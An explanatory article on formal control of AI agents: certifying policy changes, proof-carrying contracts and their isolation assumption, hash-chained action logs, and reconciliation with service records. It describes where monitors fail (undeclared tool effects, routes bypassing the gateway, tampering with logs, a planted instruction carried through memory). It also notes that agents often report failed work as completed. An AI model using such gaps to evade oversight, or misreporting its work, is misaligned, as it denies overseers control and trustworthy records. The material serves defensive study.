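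Agenra can certify that a change won't break existing work. The condition is

sequences allowed by the old policy ⊆ sequences allowed by the new policy

A sequence here is a whole series of calls and their results. Meeting the condition does not show that the new policy is safe. For example, raising the limit from one email to two meets it because everything that worked before still works, but the manager may now get two reports.

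### What Agenra proves and what it trusts

| What the proofs establish | What they take for granted |
|---|---|
| A certified change keeps every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed | Calls run one at a time, and services respond the same way under both policies |
| A value covered by an origin rule comes from the program the rule names | The system tracks every input, and that program works properly |
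| Both permission lists cover each allowed effect, and each permission stays within its limit | Every relevant call goes through the monitor |
| Confidential data can't reach an outside recipient unless a trusted program has cleared it | The labels are right, and the trusted program really removes the secrets |
| A search finds any forbidden result within a chosen number of steps | The model of possible tool results and reviewers' decisions is complete |

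Some of these proofs cover the functions that run in the product, while others cover a restricted version or a mathematical model. No proof covers the complete system, and all of them rely on the Python code that translates the policy, passes calls to Lean and runs the tools.

The core can't detect a missing rule because it only proves compliance with the policy it has. Even the added origin rule is incomplete. It requires the message to come from the program that clears the report, but doesn't control what goes into that program. An agent could give the program an attacker's text and send the output. Shivakumar and colleagues needed another rule to prevent this.

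A wrong tool description goes undetected for a similar reason. In one test, a tool deleted several items, but its declaration didn't list all of them. The monitor checked the listed effects correctly and still allowed an undeclared deletion. The proof can't correct the declaration because the declaration is one of its premises.

Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra on 51 policy changes. It certified all 21 that preserved legitimate work and none of the 30 that broke some of it. Because they wrote these changes themselves, the result doesn't establish how many real changes Agenra could certify. They also tested one real change, in which Dyad, an open-source app builder, raised its agent's free-message limit from five to ten. Agenra certified it, although its model of Dyad didn't give back the allowance when a message failed, as Dyad does.

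Checking most changes took about a tenth of a second. Searching whole workflows for forbidden results took 0.8 seconds for up to six steps, but 154 seconds for up to eight, with over 12 million possibilities examined. Searching the nightly agent's 52 actions would take far too long unless someone found a way to treat the row corrections as one repeated step.

Other engines can enforce the same rules as Agenra. On the report task, Agenra and a version built on CaMeL's policy engine, with added code for recipients, limits and approvals, both gave the required answer in all 384 test cases. In Agenra, those limits are declarations that a program can analyse before a change takes effect.

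### Requiring a proof for every call

Agenra's developers prove properties of the monitor beforehand. Proof-Carrying Contracts also requires the agent to supply a new proof with each call. The Airlock, which controls the tools, writes the statement to be proved so that the agent can't prove something easier instead.

The statement uses two ingredients. *D*(*s*, *s*′) means that, according to the tool's description, the call could take the system from state *s* to state *s*′. *C*(*s*′) means that *s*′ complies with the contract. For every compliant state *s* that fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove

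(there is some *s*′ with *D*(*s*, *s*′)) and (for every *s*′, *D*(*s*, *s*′) ⇒ *C*(*s*′))

Suppose the nightly agent has changed 49 rows and asks to change another. The call could fail and leave the count at 49, or succeed and raise it to 50. Both outcomes comply with the limit of 50, so a proof exists. If the count is already 50, the call could raise it to 51, so the statement is false and the checker will reject any supposed proof. The opening condition matters because a tool description might list no outcomes for some input. Without that condition, the agent could then truthfully claim that every listed outcome was safe.

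The system may change while the agent is writing its proof, so Ciliberto and colleagues let the proof cover a stated number of the Airlock's own control steps. If more steps than that have passed, the agent has to try again from a newer view of the system.

Their main theorem states that the agreed protection holds from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent is and whatever it requests. It rests on seven assumptions:

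- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The tool descriptions cover every state a call can pass through, including changes made by others in the meantime.
- The contract starts in a compliant state, and the Airlock's control routine preserves compliance between calls.
- The Airlock follows its procedure, so the call it checked is the call it runs.
- The Airlock's records describe the outside world correctly.
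- The contract's terms are sufficient for the protection the parties want.
- The agent can affect the system only through calls that the Airlock runs.

The last of these is the *isolation* assumption. It rules out changes through files, network connections, shared memory or other processes, and any influence by the agent on a tool after the call has begun. An agent with a shell and the database password would break this assumption, so the theorem would still be correct but wouldn't apply to that company's system.

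Ciliberto and colleagues suggest meeting the assumption with a container or small virtual machine that has no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials, and no network route except, where necessary, to the model's provider. Testing is needed to establish whether a particular machine meets this description.

Mistakes in the contract or tools can get through because of the other assumptions. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, so an agent could prove compliance and still book a useless trip. A tool description that omits an effect defeats the proof, just as an incomplete declaration does in Agenra.

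Ciliberto and colleagues have written their definitions and proofs in Lean, so a computer has checked the reasoning. They leave for later evaluation whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents can find proofs in time, and what the process costs. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, which protects the contract but may leave the work undone. The nightly agent's limits mostly need simple arithmetic, so it would be one of the easier cases.

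### The record of one action

An investigator needs to connect what the owner permitted with what the service did. For the deployment that timed out, the gateway could write three entries:

```
ENTRY 1187   before sending the request
  previous entry      hash of entry 1186
  time                2026-10-07 02:00:05
  principal           nightly agent, acting for the operations manager
  grant               version 14
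  exact arguments     service = billing; version = 8.2; replaces = 8.1
  decision            allow; deployment 1 of 1; manager's approval used
  request identifier  deploy-billing-2026-10-07

ENTRY 1188   after 30 seconds
  previous entry      hash of entry 1187
  request identifier  deploy-billing-2026-10-07
  service result      no reply

ENTRY 1189   after checking the platform
  previous entry      hash of entry 1188
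  request identifier  deploy-billing-2026-10-07
  confirmed effect    one deployment of version 8.2, at 02:00:07
```

The record includes the grant's version, so that somebody in December can find the limits that applied in October, and the exact arguments, so that they can check the decision again. The service result and the confirmed effect need separate fields because a deployment can happen even if the service doesn't reply. The gateway also records refusals, and it writes its first entry before acting, as the Action Evidence Boundary draft requires. The agent writes none of the record because agents often report work as completed when it has gone wrong.

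Many existing logs lack these fields. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an attempt to check agents' past logs against rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times. The checker caught most attack chains, but it also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

Investigators also can't tell from a log of actions why an agent acted. Suppose the nightly agent reads a customer's planted instruction on Monday, saves it in its notes, and tries to email a stranger on Thursday. The log of tool calls shows only Thursday's attempt. Shah and Kathrotia propose also recording each time information moves within the agent's software, such as when it saves a memory, summarises a long conversation, restores an earlier state or passes work to a sub-agent. Each entry identifies the input and output, so an investigator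 can trace Thursday's attempt back to the instruction the agent read on Monday. Recording summaries matters because they can lose instructions. In one set of tests that the paper cites, automatic summaries kept an average of only 17 percent of users' constraints.

The records were tested on 240 constructed runs, half of which contained a fault, such as a reused approval or an instruction lost in a summary.

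| Kind of log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace in OpenTelemetry's format for generative AI | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's records, checked without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| The same records, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The records were designed to capture these kinds of faults, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random sample of real failures. The records added little overhead. Entries averaged 524 bytes, and the median time to write an entry and run the checks that need no model was under 0.1 milliseconds for each kind of entry.

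### Detecting changes to the log

Somebody who misuses the agent may try to alter its record. A *tamper-evident* log doesn't prevent this, but makes the alteration detectable. The usual method is a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains a digest of the one before:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

*H* is a hash function, so any change to an entry changes its digest and every later one. This exposes four kinds of tampering:

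- *Editing.* If somebody changes "version 8.2" to "version 8.1" in entry 1187, its digest no longer matches the one stored in entry 1188.
- *Deletion.* If they remove entry 1188, entry 1189 refers to a digest that isn't there.
- *Reordering.* If they swap two entries, each follows the wrong digest.
- *Forking.* If they keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, the versions have different final digests, which the two people can compare.

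A person who controls the whole log could edit an entry and then recalculate everything after it. They could also delete the most recent entries, leaving a shorter chain that still looks valid. To make such changes detectable, the company can regularly send the latest digest to someone that person doesn't control.

Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder combines these methods. It chains the entries, groups them into *Merkle trees*, which summarise many entries in a single digest, and can publish those digests on a public ledger. They report that it detected edits, deletions, reordering and forks in tests on synthetic workloads. These tests concerned changes to entries already recorded. Recording an action added about 48 microseconds.

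A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones, and it can't include actions that nobody recorded. Shah and Kathrotia assume that attackers can't alter the software that writes the log, and they list unrecorded routes and floods of events as open problems. A gate's log also omits any change that bypasses the gate, as over a third of the changes did in the permission-gate study.

### Comparing the log with the services' records

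The database, hosting platform and mail service keep their own records, so the company should compare them with the gateway's log. This is called *reconciliation*, the same term accountants use for checking a company's books against its bank statements.

| Gateway's log | Service's record | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One deployment | The same deployment | The records agree |
| One deployment | None | The request failed or hasn't arrived yet |
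| None | One deployment | Something bypassed the gateway, or the log is incomplete |
| One email | Two emails | A retry or a repeated delivery took effect twice |
| 30 rows changed | 34 rows changed | A database rule changed four more, or another program used the same account |

An effect that appears only in the service's record deserves urgent attention, because it may reveal a route that no check covers. The company should give the gateway its own account at each service so that such effects are easy to find. If employees share that account, nobody can tell their deployments from the agent's.

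Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a mismatch could trigger an agreed remedy. For example, if a payment instruction and the service's statement disagree, the remedy could be a refund from reserved money. They warn that an automatic remedy also changes an outside system, so it needs the same analysis as any other tool.

The services' records can also be incomplete or wrong. A mail provider may record one message to a mailing list without naming the list's members. A record can be wrong even if it is proven to have come from the provider. A leak through a name lookup doesn't appear in any of the three services' records.

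### Who answers for the grant?

An agent generally can't be legally held to a contract, although Ciliberto and colleagues note that the people and companies behind it may remain liable. They propose that, before work begins, the parties list every assumption a guarantee depends on. For each assumption, the parties record who accepts responsibility for it, what evidence supports it and what they will do if it fails. They can prove an assumption from others, assign it to somebody, reduce the risk with measures such as monitoring, or openly accept the risk.

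For the nightly agent, the list might begin like this:

| Question | Who answers for it | Evidence at each review |
|---|---|---|
| Does the grant still match the work the company wants? | The owner who approved it | Refused requests, totals and current recipients |
| Do the tool descriptions include every effect? | The team that runs each tool | Recent changes and the results of test calls |
| Can anything bypass the gateway? | The infrastructure team | Attempts to connect from the sandbox, and reconciliation |
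| Do the services honour keys and limits? | The suppliers, with a named employee to check | Repeated test requests and the suppliers' commitments |

Naming people beforehand matters because a log can show which step failed without showing who is responsible for it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a mathematical analysis of teams of people and agents. It found that when a team's interactions form a feedback loop and its combined autonomy exceeds a certain level, no rule for assigning responsibility can meet four basic requirements at once. Better audits don't solve this unless someone also restricts the team's autonomy.

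Current guidance mostly recommends controls already described, such as NVIDIA's limits on network access and file writes and Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. According to Zhou and Zhang, standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, such as the Model Context Protocol's authorisation specification, cover identity checks and broad scopes. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national identity system that links each agent to a verified legal person or organisation. None of these measures determines who must review a company's standing grant, so the company must decide.

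People can also use the list to see when a review can't wait for the next renewal. If the mail provider announces that it will stop recognising repeated requests, the employee responsible for that assumption should pause the nightly email until somebody finds another way to prevent duplicates.
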